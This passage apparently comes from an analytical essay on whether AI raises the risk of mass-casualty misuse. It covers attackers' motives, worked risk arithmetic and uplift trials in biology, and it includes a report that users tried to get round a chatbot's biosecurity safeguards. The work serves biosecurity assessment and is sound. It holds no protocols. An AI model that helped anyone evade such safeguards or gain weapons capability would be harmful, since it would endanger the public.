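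None of this supports the premise that misuse risk is certain. Whether attackers gain from AI at all should be judged against a world without AI, and that comparison doesn't hide a gradual rise. But the objection does mean that one model adding little to what other models offer is no evidence that AI as a whole adds little.

Critics can also demand too much evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who would depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". But a risk that has not been measured is not necessarily zero. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers who find no significant uplift to test whether any remaining effect is small enough to ignore before they claim that a system is safe. Even if the existence of attackers proves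 little, the uplift could be large or small.

### How much each doubt matters

Suppose that attackers make two serious attempts at a catastrophic attack every decade, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. The expected number of successes is 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 a decade. If AI raises the chance of success to 0.14%, the expected number rises by 0.0008 to 0.0028. If AI raises the chance to 1%, the expected number rises by 0.018 to 0.02. The table also shows the results with a 10% chance that no such attackers exist.

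| Confidence that attackers exist | Added successes a decade if AI raises the chance to 0.14% | Added successes a decade if AI raises the chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.00072 | 0.0162 |
| 100% | 0.0008 | 0.018 |

The added risk is 22.5 times greater under the higher estimate of uplift than under the lower one, but it rises by only about a ninth when confidence that attackers exist goes from 90% to 100%. Proving that attackers exist therefore leaves the larger uncertainty, the amount of uplift, unresolved.

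The figures are invented, and the result depends on the ranges chosen. For someone who began only 10% confident that anyone would attempt such an attack, becoming certain would multiply the estimated risk by ten. Hardly anyone is that doubtful that malicious actors exist, though it is more reasonable to doubt that some of them want mass death. The example also assumes that AI doesn't change the number of attempts. If AI doubled the attempts and raised the chance of success to 1%, it would add 0.038 successes a decade.

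Like the uplift ratio, a percentage increase doesn't show the starting point. The rise from 0.1% to 0.14% is a 40% increase, but it amounts to one extra success in about 12,500 years. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for this reason. The severity of the attack also matters. If each success killed a million people, the lower estimate would mean 800 expected deaths a decade and the higher one 18,000, and even 800 would justify some expense.

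Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust real numbers in such a table. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that forecasters have neither a useful class of similar past events nor a precise model from which to estimate AI risks, so their figures often differ by orders of magnitude. If they are right, nobody can say which column is correct. That uncertainty calls for modesty about catastrophe, but it doesn't justify planning for the lower column. If the higher estimate has even a one-in-ten chance of being right, and the lower one is right otherwise, the average is about 0.0025 added successes a decade, three times the lower figure.

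### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the certainty premise can answer that it removes a real source of doubt. *AI as Normal Technology* calls a risk speculative if the true risk may turn out to be zero and further research could show this. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More measurements could settle whether it would hit. The risk of misuse would be speculative on the same ground if nobody knew whether attackers existed, but they are known to exist.

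Malicious actors do exist, which is useful to know for anyone who wondered whether the threat was imaginary. But catastrophic misuse can still be speculative, because AI may turn out to give attackers no real help with it.

Critics tend to infer from the rarity of successful mass-casualty attacks that the next attempt will probably fail too. Defenders' better reply is that if earlier attackers failed because they lacked skill, their failures predict little once skill is easy to acquire. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, observes that the people and groups who have sought an apocalypse were mostly not very competent, with Aum Shinrikyo a partial exception, and fears that AI may greatly increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence". Some object that an attacker could find the same information with a search engine. Nielsen replies that this objection was reasonable for early systems,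 but that much of what an outstanding scientist does is put together published knowledge. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, likewise says the most immediate risk from AI in biology is that it lowers barriers.

Nielsen is reasoning about superintelligence, and he accepts that someone who expects AI never to become very capable has no need to worry. His reply therefore depends on the uplift being large, which is the point in dispute. It does refute the claim that past failures prove the uplift must be small.

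How much AI adds to the risk depends on why attackers have failed. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attackers have the skill, obtain the materials and escape detection, and each of these has a 10% chance, given the ones before. The chance of success is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If AI raises the chance of having the skill from 10% to 14%, the chance of success rises to 0.14%. Even if AI gives every attacker the skill, the chance of success rises only to 1%, because they still have to obtain the materials and escape detection. Suppose instead that skill is the main obstacle, with a chance of 1%, while the chances of obtaining the materials and escaping detection are 50% and 20%. The chance of success is again 0.1%, but giving every attacker the skill would raise it to 10%.

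Past failures alone don't show whether attackers lacked skill or were stopped by something else, such as missing materials or an early arrest. If AI makes skill easier to acquire, it removes only the first cause of failure. Anyone defending the argument has to show that AI also helps attackers overcome the other obstacles, or that those obstacles were never very high.

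## Which malicious actors want mass death

An attack that kills very many people requires someone who wants those deaths or will risk them for another goal. The existence of malicious actors does not prove that such a person exists, because the term covers blackmailers, separatists, doomsday cults and hostile governments, and most of these want things that mass death would not bring.

### Who would press the button

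Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, complains that researchers who study threats to human survival have examined dangerous technologies but largely ignored the people who might use them. Torres compares two imaginary worlds, one with many technologies that could wipe out a species but inhabitants who almost never resort to violence, and another with only one such technology but a warlike population. The second world is far more likely to destroy itself, though someone who counted only the technologies would think the first more dangerous.

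Torres then imagines that every person on Earth has access to a doomsday button. Anyone who pressed it to end humanity would have to be what Torres calls suicidal (willing to die) and omnicidal (wanting everyone else dead). States and political terrorists are generally neither, since they want to survive and to change the world. Even a suicide bomber usually believes that his death will help his own people to live. Some religious groups have been one or the other. The 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who killed themselves in 1997 expected to board an alien spacecraft, while other movements have held that the world must be destroyed to be saved. Torres found no notable group that was both suicidal and omnicidal.

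The paper lists five kinds of agent that might still cause an existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and any permanent, severe fall in the quality of human life. They are superintelligent AI systems, people with private grievances, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Only the last four matter here, because a superintelligence that destroyed humanity in pursuit of its own goals would be a case of misalignment rather than misuse.

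An attack can be catastrophic while falling far short of extinction. A group might want to kill a million of its enemies and hope to live on afterwards, which would make it neither suicidal nor omnicidal. Torres's finding about past groups is therefore reassuring about extinction, but much less so about an attack that devastates a country.

Some people could also cause mass death without wanting to. Torres thinks that far more people might bring about an existential disaster by accident than on purpose, and mentions a doomsday cult that accidentally releases a germ during its preparations. Contagious weapons make such accidents more likely. An attacker who wants to kill a thousand people and is careless about the consequences could cause a catastrophe, because there is no reliable way to stop the disease at a thousand deaths.

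### Criminals and political terrorists

Criminals are probably the most numerous malicious actors, and the ones most clearly using AI. Most of them want money. A fraudster needs living victims, and a gang that started an epidemic would endanger its own members and be hunted by police around the world. Extortion is a partial exception, since a gang might profit from threatening mass death, but only if it didn't have to carry out the threat.

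Criminals may also work for somebody else. In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, described Russia as "scrambling to pay criminals to do their bidding", according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*. When a state hires a criminal, its aims matter as well as his. But a criminal's willingness to burn down a warehouse for cash doesn't show that he would spread a disease in his own town.

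The motives of political terrorists are more disputed. In the 1970s the terrorism analyst Brian Jenkins argued that terrorists wanted a large audience rather than a large death toll. On this view, they use violence to get attention and concessions, and a group that kills too many people loses supporters and any prospect of a settlement. Torres similarly thinks nationalists, separatists, anarchists and Marxists are unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, because their goals usually require civilization to continue.

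The attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, are hard to reconcile with Jenkins's maxim, and he later wrote that many terrorists now wanted both a large audience and many deaths. Torres adds that religious terrorism has been deadlier and less discriminating than secular terrorism. But religious groups can also have political goals. Torres says one of al-Qaeda's ultimate goals is to implement Islamic law around the world. Al-Qaeda could want to kill thousands of its enemies, as it did in 2001, without wanting to spread a contagious disease that would kill the people it hoped to govern.

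Answering questions after his speech, McCallum said that many terrorists had long wanted some chemical, biological or radiological capability, citing al-Qaeda around the time of the 2001 attacks. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that they had not found it easy to get. He worried that AI might now help relatively unsophisticated actors if the guardrails failed.

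This supports the certainty argument better than the mere existence of terrorists does, and it comes from somebody with access to secret intelligence, though outsiders can't check it. But it's unclear how much harm these actors want to cause. "Some kind of capability" could mean the ability to poison a few dozen people, and somebody who wants that doesn't necessarily want an epidemic.

McCallum said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, in some cases with drones. He called a change in the danger from biological weapons "not yet realised", though he gave this form of misuse the most weight. According to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026), a new AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5 will try to distinguish real threats from bluster. McCallum also raised a danger other than misuse, telling his audience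 that the prospect of AI out-thinking people was "genuinely novel" and deserved serious attention, including from MI5.

### Apocalyptic groups

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best evidence that an organised group can want mass death. It believed that Armageddon was coming as a third world war, which only its members and people "with great karma" would survive. According to Torres, Aum released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 to start the apocalypse. The attack killed 12 people by Torres's count and 14 by Amodei's, and sickened up to 5,000.

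The cult had also tried to make biological weapons. Amodei writes that Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, tried to produce anthrax and Ebola for the cult. As of 1995 he still lacked the expertise and resources to succeed.

Aum is therefore a strong counterexample to the claims that nobody wants mass death and that those who want it are too disorganised to pursue it. The cult had scientific training and persisted with difficult projects. It also expected to survive, so it would fail Torres's test for a group that wants human extinction, but it is still a very good candidate for catastrophic misuse. The failure of its biological weapons programme is what one would expect if lack of skill was an obstacle, and Amodei uses it this way when he says the bar is substantially lower now and AI could lower it further. The failure is weaker evidence about how much AI would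 have helped, since Endo was also short of resources.

Writers on this subject return to Aum so often partly because there are few other groups like it. Torres also classes Islamic State as apocalyptic. Its followers expected a final battle against the West near the Syrian town of Dabiq and believed they were helping to bring it about. But Islamic State also wanted to build and expand a caliphate, which gave it reasons to keep people alive in the territory it meant to rule.

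The terrorism researchers Jessica Stern and J.M. Berger, whom Torres quotes, think such groups are the most likely to commit acts of barbarism because they do not worry about offending political supporters. This removes the restraint Jenkins had in mind but not the others, such as members' wish to survive or the difficulty of keeping a large plot secret.

Torres expected apocalyptic terrorism to grow. Climate change, species loss and rapid technological change would put societies under stress, and people under extreme stress sometimes turn to apocalyptic beliefs. Even if the proportion of extremists among believers stayed the same, population growth would increase their number. The weakness of this forecast is that people who expect the end of the world rarely try to hasten it. In a 2010 poll that Torres cites, 41% of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, and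 almost none of them have tried to bring on Armageddon.

Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* also treats the number of would-be destroyers, Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, as changeable. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of them, and names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is an astrophysics graduate who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth.

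A novel can make this path from victim to mass murderer believable, but it can't show how often people take it. More usefully, Ćirković argues that governments might enlarge the residual if they responded to the threat with ever more surveillance and policing, because this might create the conditions that radicalize people. He thinks that deradicalizing even some people in the residual would gain time, particularly as an attack may need a minimum number of participants. On this view, nobody can infer the future number of would-be destroyers from the present one.

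### Lone attackers

techUK's *MI5 Director General issues latest threat update*, which reports on McCallum's 2025 speech, says that people acting alone or in small groups had become the main focus of MI5's terrorism investigations. MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attacks since the start of 2020.

Torres considers people with idiosyncratic grievances especially worrying because there are potentially so many of them. Torres thinks it plausible that Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999, would both have pressed a doomsday button. They wanted an attack as spectacular as the Oklahoma City bombing, which had killed 168 people four years earlier. They built 99 improvised explosive devices and turned propane tanks into bombs. They killed 13 people, but the propane bombs failed to explode. If those bombs had worked, all 488 students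 in the cafeteria could have died.

Other attackers with a grudge have been more selective. In 2004, after a long dispute over planning rules, the Colorado welder Marvin Heemeyer spent more than two hours demolishing buildings in his town with an armoured bulldozer. Nobody died except Heemeyer, who shot himself. Some residents said he had taken care not to hurt anyone, though Torres notes that luck may have helped prevent other deaths, since Heemeyer fired at propane tanks. Theodore Kaczynski killed people with his bombs, but his larger aim was to dismantle industrial civilization. Torres thinks he would probably have pressed a button that achieved this, accepting the resulting deaths although they were not his goal.

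These are guesses about what people would do with a weapon they never had, and imagining a button probably makes the guesses too high. Pressing a button takes a second, whereas a murderer who had to work on a weapon for months would have time to lose interest, change his mind, confide in somebody or be arrested. Still, some murderers are patient, as the Columbine killers were when they built 99 explosives. Their attack fell short of their intentions because of a technical failure, and people who expect AI to give competent advice worry that it would help future attackers avoid such failures.

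### Insiders

An insider has legitimate access to dangerous material or knowledge and needs much less help. The standard example is the anthrax letters sent to American news organisations and two senators in 2001. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a researcher in the US government's biodefence programme. He died in 2008, before a court could test the case.

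If the FBI was right, the letters show that scientific ability and a willingness to kill can occur in the same person. They are much weaker evidence of a wish for mass death, because the sender announced the anthrax in writing and advised some recipients to take penicillin, which would be strange for somebody trying to kill as many people as possible. The FBI's suspect already had professional training and access to a laboratory, so this is a poor example of an attack that a chatbot's refusals might have prevented. But Amodei fears that people who already have expertise could use AI to cause destruction on a larger scale.

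### The propensity objection

An AI system might be able to help with a biological attack even if no malicious person wants that help. Amodei calls this the best objection to his fears and says he has rarely seen it raised. The unskilled attackers AI would help most tend to be disturbed individuals, and a biological weapon may not suit them. It could infect the person who releases it, it is hard to aim at particular people, and it offers nothing to someone with military-style fantasies. Preparing it might take months even with AI explaining each stage, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience.

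Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection to rely on". A loner's motives can change for any reason or none, and ideological terrorists are often patient, as the hijackers of September 2001 were. Even if the motive is extremely rare, it has to arise only once, and he expects that somebody will eventually want to kill as many people as possible and will turn to biology to do it. As biology advances, attackers may also become able to target people of a particular ancestry, which would attract killers who are now put off by indiscriminate weapons.

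The point about ideological terrorists is the strongest, because the objection is about loners, not disciplined groups. But these terrorists are also the most likely to have a cause and a community that an epidemic would damage. The hijackers' patience is evidence that such a group could complete a biological project, but not that it would choose one.

Succeeding "only once" still requires a single person or group to want to kill indiscriminately, choose a biological weapon over a gun or a bomb, keep working for months and then succeed. Suppose that 500 people a year worldwide set out to kill as many strangers as they can, and that AI enables one in ten of those who choose biology and persist to make a working weapon. The table shows two sets of invented figures for the remaining conditions.

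| | Higher guess | Lower guess |
|---|---|---|
| People who set out to kill as many as possible each year | 500 | 500 |
| Share who choose a biological weapon | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of those who persist | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 |
| Share of those who succeed | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected successes per year | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Average interval between successes | 20 years | 2,000 years |

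Malice is equally common in both columns and AI gives the same help, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from what malicious people prefer and how long they persist. Amodei can fairly answer that nobody knows which column is closer to the truth, and that one attack in 20 years that killed a million people would average 50,000 deaths a year. That is a good argument for precautions, but it does not make such an attack certain on any timescale that matters to a government or a company.

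### Fashions in violence

Amodei's remarks on how murderers choose their methods support both sides. In a footnote he says the style of mass murder works "almost as a grotesque sort of fad". Serial killers were very common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s and often copied better-known ones. In the 1990s and 2000s mass shootings became more common and serial killers less so. Amodei knows of no technological change that would explain the shift, and thinks violent people were copying each other.

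If he is right, the present lack of interest in biological weapons could end quickly, because one notorious attack might make them fashionable among people who had never considered them. But the same history suggests that what a technology makes possible has little influence on what murderers do. Guns were available throughout the decades when serial killing was in fashion. So if killers follow fads, they may not soon adopt an easier way of killing just because it exists. The anthrax letters of 2001 received enormous publicity but did not start a wave of similar killings, although few people could have imitated them.

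### Educated terrorists

Amodei acknowledges that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which is awkward for his theory that the motive and the ability tend not to occur in the same person. Torres cites a similar finding about the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement whose largest group of members is well-educated, technologically literate men.

Amodei explains this as a selection effect. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a difficult attack and only 50 of them have the skill. All the successful attackers will come from those 50, so everyone who makes the news will look highly capable, even though 95% of the people with the motive are not. If AI removed the need for skill, the other 950 could act too. Amodei expects this to happen, and cites school shootings as a crime that requires little skill and attracts many people with little ability.

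The difficulty of an attack can explain why the people who carry it out are well educated, but most terrorist attacks are not difficult. If the people who carry out stabbings and simple bombings are also well educated, there must be another reason. Recruiters may prefer capable volunteers, or education may restrain people less than Amodei supposes. If education does restrain people less, the tens of thousands of scientists who could already make a pathogen would be about as willing as anyone else to use one. The fact that they haven't would then suggest that very few people of any kind want to, and AI would be giving the ability to people who are no more dangerous than those who already have it.

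This would not make educated terrorists harmless. Terrorists with technical degrees need less help than disturbed loners, so a moderately capable AI system might be enough for them. Anyone planning safeguards should probably worry about them sooner.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

No terrorist came close to causing the million casualties that Rees needed to win his bet with Pinker. Covid-19 did exceed that number in time, so Rees can win only if the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, which is still disputed. Even then, the result would support only his fear of error, not of terrorism. Pinker's side also deserves only modest credit, because the period ended before chatbots could help much with anything. The lack of an attack is therefore evidence only about the risk without capable AI.

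### State programmes

States have more ability than any other malicious actor and usually more to lose. McCallum said that MI5's caseload of threats from states had quadrupled in a decade. Rediff lists sabotage, assassination attempts, cyberattacks and arson among the plots, and CNA reports more than 50 arrests over the previous year in operations linked to Iran. Some of these plots were meant to kill, but a government that hires an arsonist is usually trying to hurt its enemy without provoking a war. An epidemic would risk war and might spread to the attacker's own population. Amodei, who distrusts most kinds of international cooperation on AI, thinks restraint may be possible here because "Even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks".

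Some experts nevertheless consider states the more serious biological danger. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo said that military actors had probably built, or would build, most of the worst biological weapons. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Guardian analysis of McCallum's speech, reports a similar opinion from Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London. She is most concerned about states and organisations that already have experienced scientists, secure laboratories and the necessary equipment. She thinks AI would amplify their expertise rather than replace it.

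Ngo and Lentzos mainly discuss ability. A state may build a weapon of mass destruction to deter an enemy or to hold in reserve, without wanting to kill millions of people. That makes deliberate use less likely, but the weapon could still escape by accident, and a future government may have different intentions. An employee may also misuse what the programme gives him, as the FBI believes Ivins did. A state's weapons programmes can therefore contribute to a catastrophe it did not want, which is one reason to treat them as dangerous even if its leaders are cautious.

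Whether states or terrorists are the main danger matters for policy. Ngo pointed out that people who worry about terrorists usually want to restrict open models, whereas people who worry about states might want more of them. A state will have capable AI it can use for attack whether or not anybody publishes a model, while open models could help others defend themselves. He offered this as an example of how conclusions might flip, and it would hold only if open models helped defenders more than they helped terrorists. But it shows a problem for the claim that misuse safeguards cannot be wasted, because a chatbot's refusals do little against a government with its own model.

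State scientists might use commercial models too, and it can be hard to tell what they intend. Enikos reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists in unnamed countries had tried to use its chatbot Claude for research that may have involved dangerous viruses or toxins. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said that nobody could determine whether or how the research was related to a state weapons programme. He would want to know about the scientists' publications, institutions and funding.

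In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson finds this too relaxed, because the users had hidden their identities and tried to get round the safeguards. Hiding one's identity is a reason for suspicion, though a scientist with a lawful project might also do it if the safeguards kept blocking his work. Even with access to the conversations, Anthropic could more easily identify behaviour that looked dangerous than establish that anyone wanted mass death.

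## How much AI adds to what attackers can do

Someone who wants to cause mass death, and has the patience to work towards it, still needs the ability to do it. Critics and defenders of the certainty argument disagree most about how much AI improves that ability. Researchers have tried to measure the improvement in biology by comparing people who have a chatbot with people who have only the internet. The gains were large for problems solved at a computer, but much smaller and less certain for hands-on laboratory work.

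### A trial in a working laboratory

In early 2025, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether such a model could help a beginner do laboratory work. To find out, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind chatbots.)

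Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone worked independently in a fully equipped laboratory, with no teacher and no written method to follow. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

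The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind that laboratories routinely use. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

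The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. AI users also reached that goal about six days earlier. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of them, more AI users than internet users completed the step. AI seems to have helped people start and get further, but very few in either group finished.

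In the internet group, which is the baseline, five beginners completed the central tasks using search engines, videos and other ordinary sources. People had thought of growing cells as a skill that students learn from a mentor, but it was much easier for beginners than the researchers had assumed. This weakens the hope that the need for manual skill alone keeps untrained people out. But the participants were paid for their time, and none of them had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into a complete project.

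### What the interval permits

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range.

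If one beginner in ten would succeed at such a task without AI, the best estimate is that 14.2% would succeed with it, with an interval from 7.4% to 26.2%. AI could therefore have lowered the success rate, left it unchanged, or more than doubled it. The statistical model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. A fivefold or tenfold improvement is very unlikely, at least for an average beginner using the AI models of that summer.

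Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasts for the same two groups were 12% and 27%. Both the researchers and the forecasters therefore expected AI to slightly more than double the completion rate, which the interval still allows. But the forecasters were badly wrong about how many people would finish in each group, particularly with AI.

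Low completion rates also made a real effect hard to detect. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a doubling and somewhat stronger evidence against a tripling, but it can't support the claim that AI adds nothing.

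The interval also describes a single task, and an attack involves many. Gains could in principle multiply across tasks. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely at each of three successive stages, success at all three would be about 2.9 times as likely. The trial showed no sign of this, as the same statistical model estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the three central tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

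If the ratio for a typical task did apply to whole attacks, the best estimate of 1.42 would add 0.0008 successes a decade in the earlier example of two attempts a decade, each with a 0.1% chance of success without AI. The top of the interval would add 0.0032, or about one more success every 3,000 years, and the bottom would subtract 0.0005. These figures hold the number of attempts constant, and a laboratory trial with willing, paid participants can't show whether AI would lead more people to try.

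### Larger gains at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reached a much higher figure in the same month, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. ("In silico" means done on a computer, and "dual-use" work has both peaceful and harmful applications.) They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments questions and exercises from eight sets. One set was the Virology Capabilities Test, the practical troubleshooting test on which o3 had beaten most experts. Across the eight sets, people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

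Four of the eight sets also had scores from experts who had used the internet but not AI. On three of those four, the novices with AI did better than the experts. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The result is good evidence that a patient beginner with a chatbot can produce answers of expert quality, but weaker evidence that the beginner has become as capable as an expert.

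The study has other limitations. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each. A few participants found questions from two of the public tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early for one of those tests. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which could have affected how hard they tried. These limitations seem unlikely to explain away a fourfold difference, but they make its exact size less reliable.

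Anthropic's figure lies between those of the two studies. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei writes that the company's measurements as of mid-2025 pointed to possibly large gains in some of the skills involved, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He does not describe the experiments in the essay. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's internal trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift on acquiring biological weapons. They also report that earlier uplift studies in general had very few participants, sometimes only eight to ten.

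| Source | What was compared | Ratio of success or accuracy, with AI to without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Completing three central laboratory tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues | Typical laboratory task, pooled estimate | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |
| Amodei | Anthropic's measurements in several relevant areas | "perhaps" 2 to 3 | Not stated |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on eight sets of computer-based problems | 4.16 | 2.63–6.87 |

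The interval for a typical laboratory task includes a doubling but not a tripling. That doesn't refute Amodei, because Anthropic may have measured success at something else, such as drawing up a plan. For the same reason, we can't conclude from his figure that beginners would do two or three times as well in the laboratory.

### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

Both studies used systems available in mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models do not explain why their results differ. The difference must come mainly from what people had to do and how they used the AI's help.

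Some laboratory skills are hard to put into words and easier to learn by watching. That may be why both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. As the weeks passed, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less than they first believed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

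Beginners also struggle to recognise a bad answer. In tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, experts write the questions in the correct technical terms, and the model only has to answer. A beginner has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong and know what to ask next. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet users, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

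Many people got less out of the models than they could have. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. More skilled users might therefore gain more than the average participant did. But using AI more does not seem to be enough, since the heaviest users in the laboratory were no more successful at growing cells than the others.

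*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, similarly suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Participants in the laboratory trial had to find their own methods and choose their own materials, so its results already include whatever the models contributed to planning. It would therefore be wrong to treat the fourfold gain as the help an attacker gets with planning and the laboratory result as the help he gets afterwards. The laboratory trial is the better guide to whether a beginner could do the practical work.

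The trial's estimate may still be too high or too low. An attacker could study at home, consult other people and keep going for longer than eight weeks, all of which the trial ruled out. But he would also have to find a laboratory and obtain the materials, which the trial provided. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such randomized controlled trials (RCTs) overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

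The two studies also covered only beginners. AI could help trained biologists more than novices, because they can spot a model's mistakes and have the practical skill to act on good advice, or it could add little to what they already know. GovAI calls for researchers to start piloting new ways to measure how much AI helps experts. The difference between novices and experts matters for the argument about motive, because the educated terrorist and the state scientist start with much more knowledge and skill than the disturbed loner.

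### What has changed since mid-2025

The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Developers have released several generations of models since then. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and mention newer systems specialized for biology that make far fewer mistakes in analysing sequences and writing laboratory methods.

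Better models would probably help most where the models' errors held people back, as they did in DNA assembly. They would help less where the difficulty was a beginner's unsteady technique, unless better interfaces or laboratory automation took over part of the work. The ratio could therefore have risen well above 1.42 without anyone measuring it. GovAI would like trials, ideally every six months, to check whether test scores still predict what people can do. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still cited the mid-2025 trial for evidence about novices in the laboratory. The review also cites work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from manufactured DNA. That is a warning sign, but it doesn't establish that a novice could follow the guidance.

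The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small study, without laboratory work, that found no statistically significant difference between Reflection's model Beam and an existing model, Kimi K3. This comparison helps assess whether releasing Beam adds to the danger from models people can already use, but it can't show how much either model helps attackers beyond what they could do with a search engine.

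The main evidence on the newest systems is therefore developers' conclusions from their own tests. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a scientific or technical degree outside biology through the whole process of producing a biological weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons, but not its threshold for novel ones.

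AI help with a known weapon mainly increases the number of people who can carry out an attack, or their chance of success. Help with a novel weapon could also increase the harm each successful attack does, because doctors may have no treatment for it and authorities may not be looking for it. Amodei's most extreme example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Other organisms might be unable to break them down. He thinks only a model far more capable than those of January 2026 could speed up the creation of mirror life.

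Anthropic's judgement on known weapons makes it harder to use a 2025 trial to dismiss the danger. But a threshold is a yes-or-no decision, so it gives no ratio to compare with 1.42 or 4.16. The developer defines the threshold, chooses the tests and interprets the results, and may treat a threshold as reached because it cannot rule the danger out. Anthropic has a commercial reason to understate the danger of its models and perhaps a reputational reason to take it seriously in public. Outside researchers would need to repeat a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues with a current model to establish the size of the effect.

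Developers have also tested whether their models can help with conventional weapons. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* quotes Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models. The team found that, for some military and intelligence tasks, models could do what only a few highly trained experts could do before. This finding doesn't show how much better an armed group would fight with the models' help.

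### The sceptics' objections and Amodei's replies

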